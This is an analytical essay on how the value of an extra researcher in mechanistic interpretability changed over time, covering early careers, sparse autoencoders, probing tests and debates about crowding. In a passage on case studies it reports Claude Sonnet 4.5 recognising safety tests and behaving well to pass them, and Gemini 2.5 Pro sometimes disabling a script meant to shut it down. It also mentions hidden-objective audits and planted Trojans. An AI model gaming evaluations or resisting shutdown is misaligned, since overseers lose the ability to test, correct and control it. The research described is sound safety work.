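Several people who joined mechanistic interpretability early now lead teams in it, and their experience is part of what OpenAI would have been buying with Goodfire. Jobs, citations and influence are personal gains, separate from counterfactual impact, which depends on what would have happened if a person had not done the work. If two groups are weeks away from the same discovery, whoever publishes first gets the reputation, but the other group would have published the result almost as soon.

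### Who did well

| Researcher | Early work | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Olah | Neurons and circuits in image models, 2017–2020 | Co-founder of Anthropic |
| Nick Cammarata | Curve detectors, 2020 | Researcher at Goodfire |
| Arthur Conmy | Indirect-object circuit, 2022 | Runs an applied interpretability team at Google DeepMind |
| Neel Nanda | Modular addition, 2023 | Leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team |
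| Hoagy Cunningham | Sparse autoencoders, 2023 | Researcher at Anthropic |

Olah has no university degree. He dropped out, won a $100,000 fellowship for young people, and got an internship at Google Brain that lasted two years. He later led OpenAI's interpretability team before helping to found Anthropic. For much of that time his subject had little prestige. In a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he recalled a longtime colleague telling him matter-of-factly that all interpretability research was "bullshit". Opinions like that hurt, but they also kept competitors away. Olah, whose own bet was on interpretability, has compared choosing research problems to investing, where you can beat the market by holding a true belief that few others share.

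Nanda started out more conventionally. He studied maths at Cambridge, spent his summers in quantitative finance, then tried three AI safety internships, none of which he much enjoyed. Olah hired him as roughly the fourth member of Anthropic's interpretability team. He left after a few months to work independently, then joined DeepMind expecting to be an ordinary researcher. The team's lead stepped down a few months later and Nanda took over, "by accident", as he told 80,000 Hours in September 2025. He was then 26. He probably joined DeepMind in 2023, since AXRP (2023), an AI safety podcast, still described him as independent that February, though a profile by 80,000 Hours gives the year as 2022.

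Nanda puts his success down mostly to luck. He told 80,000 Hours that in a fast-growing field "you can become one of the most experienced people extremely fast", for reasons that have little to do with ability. This fits the dates, though successful people often say such things out of modesty. In 2023, a researcher with two years' experience was a veteran of transformer circuits, but would have been a beginner in most sciences. Nanda gained seniority and influence, but not obviously money, since he had turned down an offer from the trading firm Jane Street. His influence is clear from *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), where he described moving his whole team towards more practical goals after his own views had changed.

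Citations are harder to use as evidence. The 2018 average of 23 per *Distill* paper was far below what a popular machine learning paper collects, and later totals mostly follow the size of the field. If a fixed share of the mechanistic interpretability papers at the five leading AI conferences cited an early paper, about 71% of the citations it received from them between 2023 and 2025 would date from 2025. An early author can therefore become much more cited without doing anything new. Output is a little more informative. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists Nanda as an author of at least five papers from 2023, two of them at workshops.

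### Adding numbers on a clock

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which established Nanda's reputation as an independent researcher, explains how a small network adds. The team trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, with the count restarting at 0 after 112, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got those right but failed on the rest, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call *grokking*.

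The team worked out the algorithm from the weights:

1. The network turns each number into an angle, like the position of a hand on the clock.
2. It combines the two angles with formulas from school trigonometry, which gives the angle for the sum.
3. For each possible answer, it turns the hand back by that answer and takes the cosine of the angle that remains. The cosine is largest, at 1, when the answer is right.
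4. It does this with hands that move at five different speeds and adds up the results.

The network needs several speeds because one hand can't clearly separate the right answer, which scores 1, from the closest wrong answers, which score 0.998. Only the right answer gets the top score from every hand at once when the hands move at different speeds.

The team tested this account unusually well. When they removed the five key speeds from the network's computation, the network did no better than chance. When they removed the other 95% of possible speeds, it did slightly better than before. They also tracked the algorithm during training and found that it developed gradually, well before the accuracy jumped. The jump came while the network was removing its memorised answers. This matters for safety because a dangerous ability that seems to appear suddenly might have been growing measurably for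 some time. But the team had to understand the algorithm before they knew what to measure.

Nanda wasn't quite a newcomer, since he had already learned from Olah at Anthropic. But three of the paper's five authors, including him, were independent researchers, and the network was small enough for almost anyone to train. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda extended the method to other mathematical operations in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) used the original paper as a case study. Later work also showed that the result was narrow. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), researchers found that different training settings can lead a network to learn a different mechanism for the same sums.

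Someone else would probably have found Nanda's result fairly soon. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), which came out the same month, gave an exact formula for weights that solve the task in a simpler network, and reported that ordinary training finds roughly those weights. It isn't clear that this was an independent discovery, because Nanda had posted an early version of his result online in 2022. Still, grokking was a well-known puzzle, the networks took little compute to train, and other capable people were studying it.

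### Two papers, three weeks apart

The autumn of 2023 offers a better test of impact. In mid-September, Hoagy Cunningham and four co-authors released *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. On 4 October, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues). Both teams had trained sparse autoencoders on a language model and reported features that were easier to interpret than single neurons. One of Cunningham's co-authors wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that he believed the overlap had pleasantly surprised both teams.

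Cunningham's team used small public models and studied the residual stream. Anthropic built its own one-layer model, studied the 512 neurons in its MLP, and trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on 8 billion examples. The method worked in both set-ups, which was good evidence for it that neither team could have provided alone.

Neither team made much difference to when the first result became public. Cunningham's paper came out first, so the date would have been the same without Anthropic and about three weeks later without Cunningham's team. A commenter on the comparison concluded that "no one team is critical", which is fair for this result.

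It is much less certain how long the field would have waited if neither team had done the work. If results of this kind arrive at random, a single gap of three weeks gives a 95% confidence interval for the average gap that runs from under a week to about two years. The three-week gap may also be unusually short, because people discuss these two papers for having appeared so close together, and nobody keeps a list of the discoveries that only one group was close to making.

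Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* listed this general approach as one of three possible strategies in September 2022. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at Conjecture, tried it in an interim report later that year. Cunningham's team followed their example, and Bricken and colleagues also cited the report, though how directly it influenced them is unclear. Anthropic had also spent time on the alternatives, and gave up on building models without superposition after finding that their neurons could still have several meanings. In February 2023 Olah told an audience that the field's value for safety would "rise or fall" on the question of superposition, and that they could work on it without much computing power. Because the problem was so well publicized, a delay of several months to a year seems a reasonable guess.

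A few months could still matter, because a lot of work followed. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites papers that use the method to study document search, make models refuse harmful requests, and remove knowledge from models. Anthropic's version may also have sped up adoption more than a smaller paper could have, since it came with thousands of features to browse and advice on training. But the hardest people to replace were probably those who had posed the problem a year earlier, when far fewer people were working on it.

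### What three early years are worth

In the simple logarithmic model, one more researcher in a field of N adds k/N. To compare careers, treat this as the value of a year's work, and suppose the field starts with ten people and doubles every year. After t years it has 10 × 2ᵗ people. Adding up three years of work gives:

value = k/(10 ln 2) × (1 − 1/2³) ≈ 0.126k

More than half of this, 0.072k, comes from the first year. The second adds 0.036k and the third 0.018k. By then the field has 80 people, and an equally able person who enters and also works for three years contributes about 0.016k, an eighth of the early entrant's total.

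The field probably did not quite double every year. At 65% a year, the low estimate from the headcounts, entering three years later reduces the value of the work by a factor of 4.5 rather than 8. An early entrant also has to do the set-up work of a very small field. With the set-up curve used earlier, three years of work are worth 0.062k starting from a field of ten and 0.015k starting from a field of 80. This reduces the factor under yearly doubling from 8 to about 4.

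### If others would have done it anyway

If others would soon have done three-quarters of the early entrant's work without her, her contribution falls from 0.126k to 0.032k, which is only twice the late entrant's. But this treats only her as replaceable. If others would also have done half of the late entrant's work, his contribution falls to 0.008k, and hers is four times as large. If the two are equally replaceable, hers remains eight times as large.

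Most of the evidence suggests that early work was harder to replace than later work. Between 2017 and 2020, hardly anyone else was trying to read a vision network's algorithms from its weights. By 2023, two teams could arrive at the same method within three weeks of each other. Two cases aren't much to go on, but they suggest that accounting for replaceability may widen the gap between early and later work.

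A different assumption eliminates the gap in value between early and late work. Cotton-Barratt's example of logarithmic returns counted months of work, not the number of people working at any moment. If all that matters is how much the field understands by some later date, such as when dangerous AI systems arrive, then value depends on the total work done by that date. A year of work in 2020 adds as much to that total as a year of work in 2023. The early entrant's results came sooner, but that adds value only if somebody made use of them in the meantime.

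### If early work brought people in

People clearly used the early entrants' work. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, Paul Christiano gave Olah much of the credit for making him more optimistic about the field, and newcomers learned from Nanda's tutorials. In the model, a recruit who joins when the field has 80 people and stays for three years adds 0.016k. If an early entrant brings in eight such recruits, her total doubles to 0.252k, about sixteen times what one recruit adds.

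| Assumption | Enters at 10 | Enters at 80 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic model | 0.126k | 0.016k | 8 |
| With set-up costs | 0.062k | 0.015k | 4 |
| Others would have done three-quarters of the early work and half of the late work | 0.032k | 0.008k | 4 |
| Only total work by a distant date matters | same | same | 1 |
| Early entrant brings in eight others | 0.252k | 0.016k | 16 |

Speeding up the whole field could be worth even more. If the field doubles every year, moving it forward by one month means about 6% more researchers at any given time, which is worth 0.058k a year in the model. Over three years that comes to 0.17k, more than an early entrant's own research. Olah and his colleagues may well have moved the field forward by more than a month. If they did, this was probably a bigger part of their impact than anything they found inside InceptionV1, though they would share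 the credit with the people who wrote the tools, ran the training programmes and paid the salaries.

Counting recruits this way has two problems. Some would have come anyway, drawn by ChatGPT or by worries about AI. The others would have done something else, and if that was work on another AI safety agenda, the gain is only the difference in value between the two, which could be negative if the other agenda had fewer people and was just as promising. How much Nanda's mentees add to his impact depends almost entirely on what they would have done without him.

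### The people and groups who left

The table above shows only careers that worked out. Eleven people wrote the four early vision papers. Two of them, Olah and Shan Carter, also co-wrote *Towards Monosemanticity* in 2023. Two more, Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, co-wrote a 2023 OpenAI paper, cited in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), that used one language model to explain another's neurons. So at least four of the eleven were still in the field three years after *Zoom In*. Some of the others may have been too, but a typical early entrant probably gained less than Olah's story suggests. Even among Nanda's roughly 50 mentees, who had to pass a demanding selection, only about seven were at frontier AI companies, according to his interview with 80,000 Hours, and several others were in government or regulatory roles.

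Some early organisations changed direction. By 2025 Redwood Research, where most of the team behind the indirect-object circuit had worked, was mainly studying AI control. Its doubts dated from its interpretability work, when Buck Shlegeris suspected that most of a model's behaviour was messier than the tasks the team chose. Those doubts are consistent with the later move but may not have caused it.

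In early 2023, Conjecture turned to a safety agenda it called cognitive emulation. It planned to build AI systems out of steps that people can follow, instead of training a large network and trying to explain it afterwards. The change suggests that Conjecture didn't expect explanations of trained networks to arrive in time or to be good enough.

These departures matter because the entry-timing calculation gives both entrants the same k. The early entrant had to choose before anyone knew whether the methods would work beyond a small image classifier. If she gave them a one-in-four chance of working and the late entrant could be sure they did, her expected contribution was 0.032k, twice his. If she gave them less than a one-in-eight chance, waiting would have been better. Stories about successful pioneers leave out this discount for being early. Some discount is right, but it should be smaller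 than in this example, because the late entrant couldn't be sure either. Researchers were still arguing in 2025 about how much of a network anyone would ever understand.

Other researchers kept using the work of groups that had left the field. Redwood's circuit became the standard example for beginners. Conjecture moved on within months of its interim report on sparse autoencoders, and Cunningham's team used that report as the starting point for a paper published the following September.

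## When did the return to one more researcher fall?

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority, about eighteen months after two papers made the method popular. This is the clearest dated sign that an extra researcher had begun to add less, but it concerns only one method. Nobody measures the marginal return directly, and other parts of the field kept producing strong results until at least July 2026. Designing better SAEs was probably a poor use of one more researcher by mid-2024, before anyone had published the tests that showed it. The return across the whole field fell more gradually, so the decline can't be given a single date.

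### Three causes that look alike

In the simple model, one more researcher adds k/N, where N is the number of people in the field. *Crowding* raises N. Too many people work at the same time, so they duplicate each other's projects and compete for mentors. The return recovers if some of them leave.

*Exhaustion* of the easy problems depends on T, the total researcher-years of work done so far. T doesn't fall when researchers leave, so the return to one more researcher stays low until new models or tools create new easy problems.

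*Failure of a favoured method* lowers k, because the problem turns out to be less tractable than people thought. It affects everyone who uses the method, including the first person to try it, and would happen even in a field of ten researchers. The return recovers for those who switch to a better method.

Headcounts alone can't distinguish crowding from exhaustion. If the field grew by 65% a year from ten people in 2020 (the low estimate), researchers had done about 54 person-years of work by the end of 2022 and 295 by the end of 2025. Over those three years, headcount (N) rose 4.5-fold and cumulative work (T) rose 5.5-fold, so k/N and k/T fell by similar amounts. Telling the two causes apart requires looking at what the extra people worked on and how it went.

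| Cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Crowding | Several teams produce much the same result, while newcomers do well on topics that few others study |
| Exhaustion | Each notable result takes more people and computing power than the last, whatever the method |
| Failure of a method | The method loses to simple alternatives, however many people work on it |

### Complaints in 2023

Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, wrote *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence* in early 2023. He argued that interpretability was popular but had given engineers very little they could use on real problems.

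He criticised mechanistic researchers in particular for building papers around their best examples and choosing tasks so simple that a person could have written a program to do them. Engineers use neural networks for problems where nobody can write the program, so he doubted that success on the simple tasks would carry over to those problems. The explanations also took a lot of expert labour, and he thought the field should focus on generating them automatically. He was uneasy about the large programmes that were then bringing in junior researchers.

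Casper thought the work on curve detectors and modular addition left little room for doubt about how those networks worked, and he still wanted exploratory research to continue, though as a smaller share of the total. He had also helped build a test of usefulness, which he discussed on AXRP in May 2023. It measures whether interpretability tools can find Trojans, flaws planted in a network so that a particular trigger makes it misbehave.

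His criticism is good evidence that the field had produced few practical tools by early 2023, but weaker evidence that the return to one more researcher had fallen, because by his standard it had never been high. The field probably had only a few dozen full-time researchers then, so crowding is an unlikely explanation for the lack of tools.

### The rush into sparse autoencoders

After the two SAE papers of autumn 2023, the obvious next question was whether the method would work on a large model. In May 2024 Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* reported millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Anthropic also briefly let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in almost every answer because Anthropic had amplified a feature for the bridge.

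There was good reason for optimism at this point. The April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* advertised jobs and called mechanistic interpretability a small field, "although growing quite quickly". In the July issue, published two months after the scaling paper, Chris Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the most important open problem, but he had since moved on to the next five.

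Casper had published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would achieve. In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) admired the scaling paper's experiments but judged that the paper fell short of those predictions. He was beginning to worry that the research did more for Anthropic's reputation than for safety. A commenter pointed out that independent researchers could run some of the missing experiments, but not the scaling experiment.

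Many researchers worked on improving the SAE. An SAE should rebuild its input accurately and use few active entries, but these goals conflict. The original design penalises the total size of the entries, which keeps most of them at zero but also shrinks the ones that should be large. TopK SAEs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest entries and setting the rest to zero. Gated SAEs use one calculation to determine whether an entry is active and another to determine its size.

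Anthropic compared these designs in 2024 in its Transformer Circuits Thread. Both newer designs were clearly better than the original and performed about equally well. So the first team to fix the shrinking problem made a real improvement, and a second team with a different fix added little, which is roughly what you would expect in a crowded field.

It was also unclear how useful the improvements were. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by researchers who had hoped SAEs would do well, warns that better reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about. Google DeepMind's team, which spent much of 2024 on SAEs, later said that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it hadn't learned much about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. The team had shown that SAEs still worked on large models and had found designs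 with lower error, but it didn't know how low the error needed to be.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper, shows that the usual measure, the reconstruction score, can be badly misleading. The researchers used artificial data so that they knew the true features in advance. Three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Real activations may behave differently, and nobody has a list of their true features to check against. But a team could evidently have raised its reconstruction score for a year without getting much closer to the features it was looking for.

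Some of this work did help. The Matryoshka SAE, one of the later designs, changed the training rule only modestly and seems to have reduced a known fault, in which one feature activates in place of another on some inputs. DeepMind's team singled it out as an encouraging sign. Still, by mid-2024 an extra researcher could probably contribute most by comparing SAEs with simpler methods, and few people had published such comparisons.

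### The test against simple probes

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made that comparison. They wanted a task that mattered to people outside interpretability and chose detecting whether a user intends harm. The usual tool for this is a probe, the older technique from language research.

They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. A probe can use any pattern in the activations, including patterns that separate the training examples only by chance. A classifier limited to a few interpretable SAE features should pick up fewer of these chance patterns.

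The team worked with a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open Google model, and read its activations at layer 20. The experiment went as follows:

1. Collect 4,046 training prompts, using harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another.
2. Add jailbreaks to some harmful requests, which disguise the intent. Change others so that they look harmful but aren't, for example by asking only how many words the text contains.
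3. Train an ordinary probe on the activations, and train other classifiers that can use only one SAE feature or a few of them.
4. Test everything on 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training set.

The score was the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE classifier did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

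A second experiment helps explain why. The team trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of on the activations themselves. This lowered the score by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, the probe went from misranking about one pair in a thousand to about one in twenty, because the reconstruction left out information that the probe needed.

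The probe also needed far less training data. If we assume for illustration that the training prompts averaged 200 tokens, the probe needed activations for about 800,000 tokens. *Towards Monosemanticity* used 8 billion examples to train its dictionaries, ten thousand times as many. The comparison is a little unfair to SAEs, because people can reuse a trained SAE for any concept, while a probe needs new labelled data for each one.

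This was one task on one model. The probe was so close to perfect that SAEs could at best have tied with it, although the team had said beforehand that coming close would count as success. SAEs also helped the probe. The features that best separated the two datasets showed the team that only the harmless one contained questions. The probe would presumably have learned to look for question marks if the team hadn't removed this and other giveaways before the final comparison.

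Smith and colleagues changed direction because of the number of similar results from elsewhere, on probing, removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. They didn't think their own result justified the change by itself. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested SAEs in settings chosen to favour them, such as those with little data, and found that adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. SAEs did succeed at spotting bad data, but a simpler method could do the same. Anthropic had one mildly positive result, on detecting requests to misuse biology, but a more flexible kind of probe could largely match the technique behind it.

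The team concluded that SAEs were useful for exploring a model but were unlikely to transform the field, and speculated that the field had "somewhat over invested" in them. The probing experiment had only three named authors. In early 2025, three people testing a popular method could do more to redirect the field than another group refining that method, so the return to one more researcher depended heavily on the choice of project.

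### The practical turn

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's team went further. It had given up on fully reverse engineering networks and now chose projects for their likely effect on the safety of advanced AI. It would measure progress with "proxy tasks" that researchers can test on today's models, such as finding a goal that someone has hidden in one.

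Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had been moving in this direction for some time. In an interview recorded that July, Wiblin summarised Nanda's view that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be useful if combined with other methods. In a talk the day after the post came out, Nanda began with the case studies that had influenced him.

One concerned Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of bad behaviour in Anthropic's safety tests had dropped to 0%. But the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass. A team led by Jack Lindsey found a direction in the activations that represented being tested, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite all the effort put into them.

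The other case could be investigated without access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. DeepMind's researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused because it couldn't both finish its assigned task and comply. When they told it clearly that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

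DeepMind's post comes closer than most to estimating a marginal return. It claims that one more interpretability researcher will probably achieve more by working on proxy tasks in modern models than by pursuing reverse engineering. It also says that researchers can have a big impact much more easily by studying reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, than by studying SAEs, because fewer people have explored reasoning models. But on whether reverse engineering was overcrowded, the team wrote, "we find it pretty hard to tell."

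These judgements deserve weight because the team had tried both approaches, though it was also recruiting others to its new one. A commenter objected that major discoveries often come from curiosity with no practical plan behind it, and that Newton could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics. DeepMind agreed that some people should do such work but thought too many already were, since it was the kind of research that most appealed to people in the field. Results from a two-week project can't settle this, because the disagreement is about rare successes that take years.

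### What kept working

Three results from Anthropic are the best evidence that the field was still productive. Two came out in March 2025, the same month as DeepMind's announcement.

One was the auditing game that Amodei cited, in which the planted flaw was a hidden objective. Three of the four teams found it, some of them with the help of SAEs. DeepMind's team admired the exercise but noted as a weakness that investigators could search the model's training data, a small fraction of which consisted of suspicious documents that gave the objective away. Searching that data by meaning, without using the model's internals, later worked well too. The game is therefore better evidence of how to test an audit than of how much SAEs add to one.

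Circuit tracing was the more ambitious project. It uses transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs but learn to reproduce what a layer does to its input, whereas an SAE only rebuilds activations. Researchers run a prompt, record which features are active and calculate how strongly each one contributed to the next. The result is a graph of the steps between a prompt and an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and found that it planned ahead when it wrote poetry. The model also used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages, as Willison describes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. The graphs are only partial, but they were much closer to a working explanation of a commercial model than anyone had come in 2022, and they relied on a method that DeepMind's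 team had grouped with SAEs as disappointing.

The third result is from July 2026. Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that most of the brain's processing is automatic and only a small part becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* claims that language models have something with a similar function.

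Its main tool is the "Jacobian lens", which measures how much each internal activation affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). This identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does.

It is too early to say how useful this will be. Dehaene and Naccache, who have worked on the theory for many years, gave it serious attention in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Their commentary isn't fully independent, though, because they talked with Lindsey several times while Anthropic was revising the paper, partly in response to their questions. *J-Space* (2026) asked what was new, since people had already heard several times that researchers could read a model's mind.

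### How many people did it take?

| Result | People named | What they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probing test, March 2025 | 3 | An open model and SAEs that DeepMind had mostly trained already |
| Auditing game, March 2025 | 4 investigating teams, plus the people who built the game | A model trained for the purpose |
| Circuit tracing, March 2025 | 27, of whom 8 were core contributors | Transcoders trained on a commercial model |
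| Sonnet 4.5 steering, 2025 | A team of 5 | The internals of a new commercial model and a pair of prompts |
| Global workspace, July 2026 | 16, of whom 3 were core contributors | The internals of a language model and many sample texts |

The circuit tracing figures come from the author list in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, and the workspace paper figures come from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Liang, 2026), a set of slides about that paper. Author lists measure effort poorly because some people contribute a few days and others a year. If the eight core contributors to circuit tracing spent six months each, a guess for illustration, that would be four person-years of work, not counting the other 19 people or the software they already had.

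Circuit tracing was a much bigger undertaking than the work of 2022, when a small team could explain a circuit using one graphics card. The workspace paper involved fewer people than circuit tracing, and the Sonnet 4.5 work involved fewer still, which is not what we would expect if easy problems were running out everywhere. The number of people seems to have depended more on the method than on the date. Training a dictionary of features for a commercial model takes a lot of compute. Averaging measurements, as the Jacobian lens does, should take much less, and finding a steering direction from two prompts takes almost none once someone has access to the model.

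These results show that the field's total output was still growing, but they are weak evidence about the marginal return, because a 28th author would probably have changed the circuit tracing paper very little. Someone outside Anthropic couldn't have contributed until the company shared the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) shared it two months later as software for open models, which participants in the company's fellowship programme had built with an outside group, Decode Research. An extra researcher then only needed to run an open model to trace circuits, so the return to joining that line of work presumably rose, even though the field was larger than in March.

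### Do large fields slow down?

Some evidence from outside the field suggests that crowding by itself can slow a science. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed about 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects to see whether the leading papers in a subject change less often when more people publish in it.

They compared each year's 50 most-cited papers with the next year's, using a correlation that is 1 if the order stays the same and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The predicted correlation rises from 0.25 in a subject with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in one with 100,000, where the same papers tend to stay near the top. Over the same range, the predicted share of disruptive papers, which later authors tend to cite without citing the earlier work behind them, falls from 49% to 13%.

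Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers with too many papers to read judge a new one by its relation to famous ones, which discourages authors from straying far from famous work. New ideas can also arrive so quickly that they compete for attention and none spreads through the whole field. The many SAE variants, each presented as an improvement on the last, look a bit like this.

However, the effect is small, which makes it hard to apply here. After adjusting for the passage of time, Chu and Evans estimate in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that a tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation by 0.09. Their comparison starts at 1,000 papers, while mechanistic interpretability had between 100 and 200 at the main conferences in 2025. Even if the estimate held for such small fields, growth from 13 papers in 2023 to 100 in 2025 would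 raise the correlation by only 0.08, too little to notice.

The size of machine learning can't explain a change in 2024, because the field was already enormous in 2020. This is true even though interpretability papers may compete for readers with all of machine learning.

Chu and Evans also say they can't directly rule out that leading papers become entrenched because a field has matured, rather than because it has grown, since older fields tend to be larger. In their estimates, a tenfold increase in papers has about the same effect as 15 years of ageing. Their study measures citations, which don't directly show what an extra researcher adds. And interpretability has not behaved like a field stuck on its leading papers. If anything, it was quick to follow fashions. Its main subject went from image models to transformer circuits to SAEs within about three years, and less than two years after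 that, one of its leading teams had dropped SAEs as a priority.

### Which cause fits?

The best explanation for what happened to SAEs is that the method failed. An older technique that took much less compute worked almost perfectly on the same activations, and it would have done so however many people had been building SAEs. People who switched away from SAEs also did well, as one would expect if the method was the problem. For example, Subhash Kantamneni, who led the work on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, co-wrote the global workspace paper. SAEs failed only in the sense that they fell short of what people hoped for in 2023. They still help researchers discover things they weren't looking for, and nobody knows which of their faults are permanent.

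Some critics think the whole approach has failed. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argued that the field rests on a flawed assumption and had given no insight into how AI behaves. The Sonnet 4.5 result is a fairly direct counterexample to the claim about insight, because it showed Anthropic that a test had stopped working. A milder criticism is harder to answer. Each time a simple method matches an interpretability tool, there is a little less reason to think the tool is needed. But some of these simple methods, such as probes and steering directions, also use a model's internals, so their success is partly good news for people with interpretability skills. Searching the training data and reading a model's reasoning don't use internals, so their success does count against the field.

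Crowding explains why so much effort went into small differences between SAE designs. It also fits the autumn of 2023, when two teams published nearly the same finding within three weeks. But only parts of the field were crowded. Many people were refining SAEs while hardly anyone was testing them against strong alternatives, and at the end of 2025 DeepMind still described reasoning models as largely unexplored. Someone who joined in 2024 could have had a high or low return depending on which of these problems they chose.

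The case for exhaustion is strongest for the original programme of explaining a network completely. By 2025 DeepMind's team thought, much as Buck Shlegeris had suspected in 2022, that networks contain some clear structure alongside a long tail of messy rules, and that nearly all the successes had come from the clear part. If so, the first circuits were the easiest, and each further step towards a full explanation will take more work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* shows that plenty of problems remain, but not how many of them are easy.

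Outside that programme, the idea that researchers ran out of easy problems fits the evidence poorly. As the field solved easy problems, progress in AI created more. New models kept behaving in ways that nobody had studied, and researchers explained some of these behaviours with very simple methods.

The return to one more researcher was probably also falling gradually. With growth of 65% a year and logarithmic returns, the value of one more researcher halves about every 17 months, whether or not a method fails. The problems with SAEs made the decline sharper in one part of the field and easier to date. A field of ten people would have run into the same problems, and might have taken longer to discover them, because fewer people would have been free to check whether the method worked.

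## Is the field crowded now, and for whom?

By 2025, mechanistic interpretability had more beginners than it could train. It was still tiny compared with machine learning as a whole, and people in AI safety disagreed about whether it took too large a share of their field. People who call it crowded and people who call it neglected can both be right, because they are often talking about different shortages.

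### Does it take too much of AI safety?

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability over other technical work on AI safety. He taught the subject to beginners and admitted he had steered too many of them into it. At ARENA, the AI safety engineering course, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were about interpretability. Apart Research, which runs short research competitions, attracted about three times as many participants when the theme was interpretability. MATS's interpretability streams were among its most competitive, and Segerie said people worked hard to get in, failed and lost motivation.

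He was less sure that senior researchers were making the same mistake. Redwood and Conjecture had partly moved on, though several other organisations had active teams.

This complaint is about the field's share of AI safety workers, so it depends on how useful the work is. Segerie thought other methods could probably achieve each of interpretability's goals more easily. Many researchers hoped to use interpretability to catch a model deceiving its developers. Evan Hubinger had sorted interpretability abilities into eight levels, of which only the top two would help against deception, and Segerie thought the field had reached level two. Segerie also expected the first dangerous models to do much of their planning in written English, which people could read.

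He also doubted the plan to list all of a model's features and look for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns may only show that the model can recognise a gun. Dangerous abilities such as hacking are made up of many parts that look harmless on their own.

He thought interpretability might even do harm by giving people a false sense that they understood a model or by helping companies look responsible. It might also speed up AI development, since work on induction heads had already inspired better model designs. He still wanted some people to work on it. He thought it was very good at attracting technical people to AI safety, but he wanted most of them to move on to other work, such as building benchmarks for dangerous abilities, attacking models to find weaknesses or working out technical details for regulators.

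### What his critics conceded

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, strongly disagreed. He replied that big breakthroughs have uses nobody can foresee, just as nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before knowing what it was. Segerie answered that this argument would justify almost any research. That is a fair objection, but Ngo also thought, more specifically, that interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of how neural networks learn. Even so, he agreed that people were "probably overweighting it" if Segerie's figures for junior researchers were representative.

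The ARENA figure of 14 projects out of 16 may not be representative. An organiser of the course replied that the final projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and didn't have to be about safety. Participants had spent a lot of time around interpretability researchers, so they chose projects in that area. The figure shows what attracted beginners in one course, but is weak evidence of what they did afterwards.

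Segerie had quoted Hubinger on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability. Hubinger replied that the other methods were even harder, and he doubted that a deceptive model would write down its deception in a form people could read. A Google DeepMind researcher described interpretability as a bet on new abilities that could support better alignment techniques. The researcher added that anything useful for building safe AI could also be useful for building AI in general, so this objection isn't specific to interpretability.

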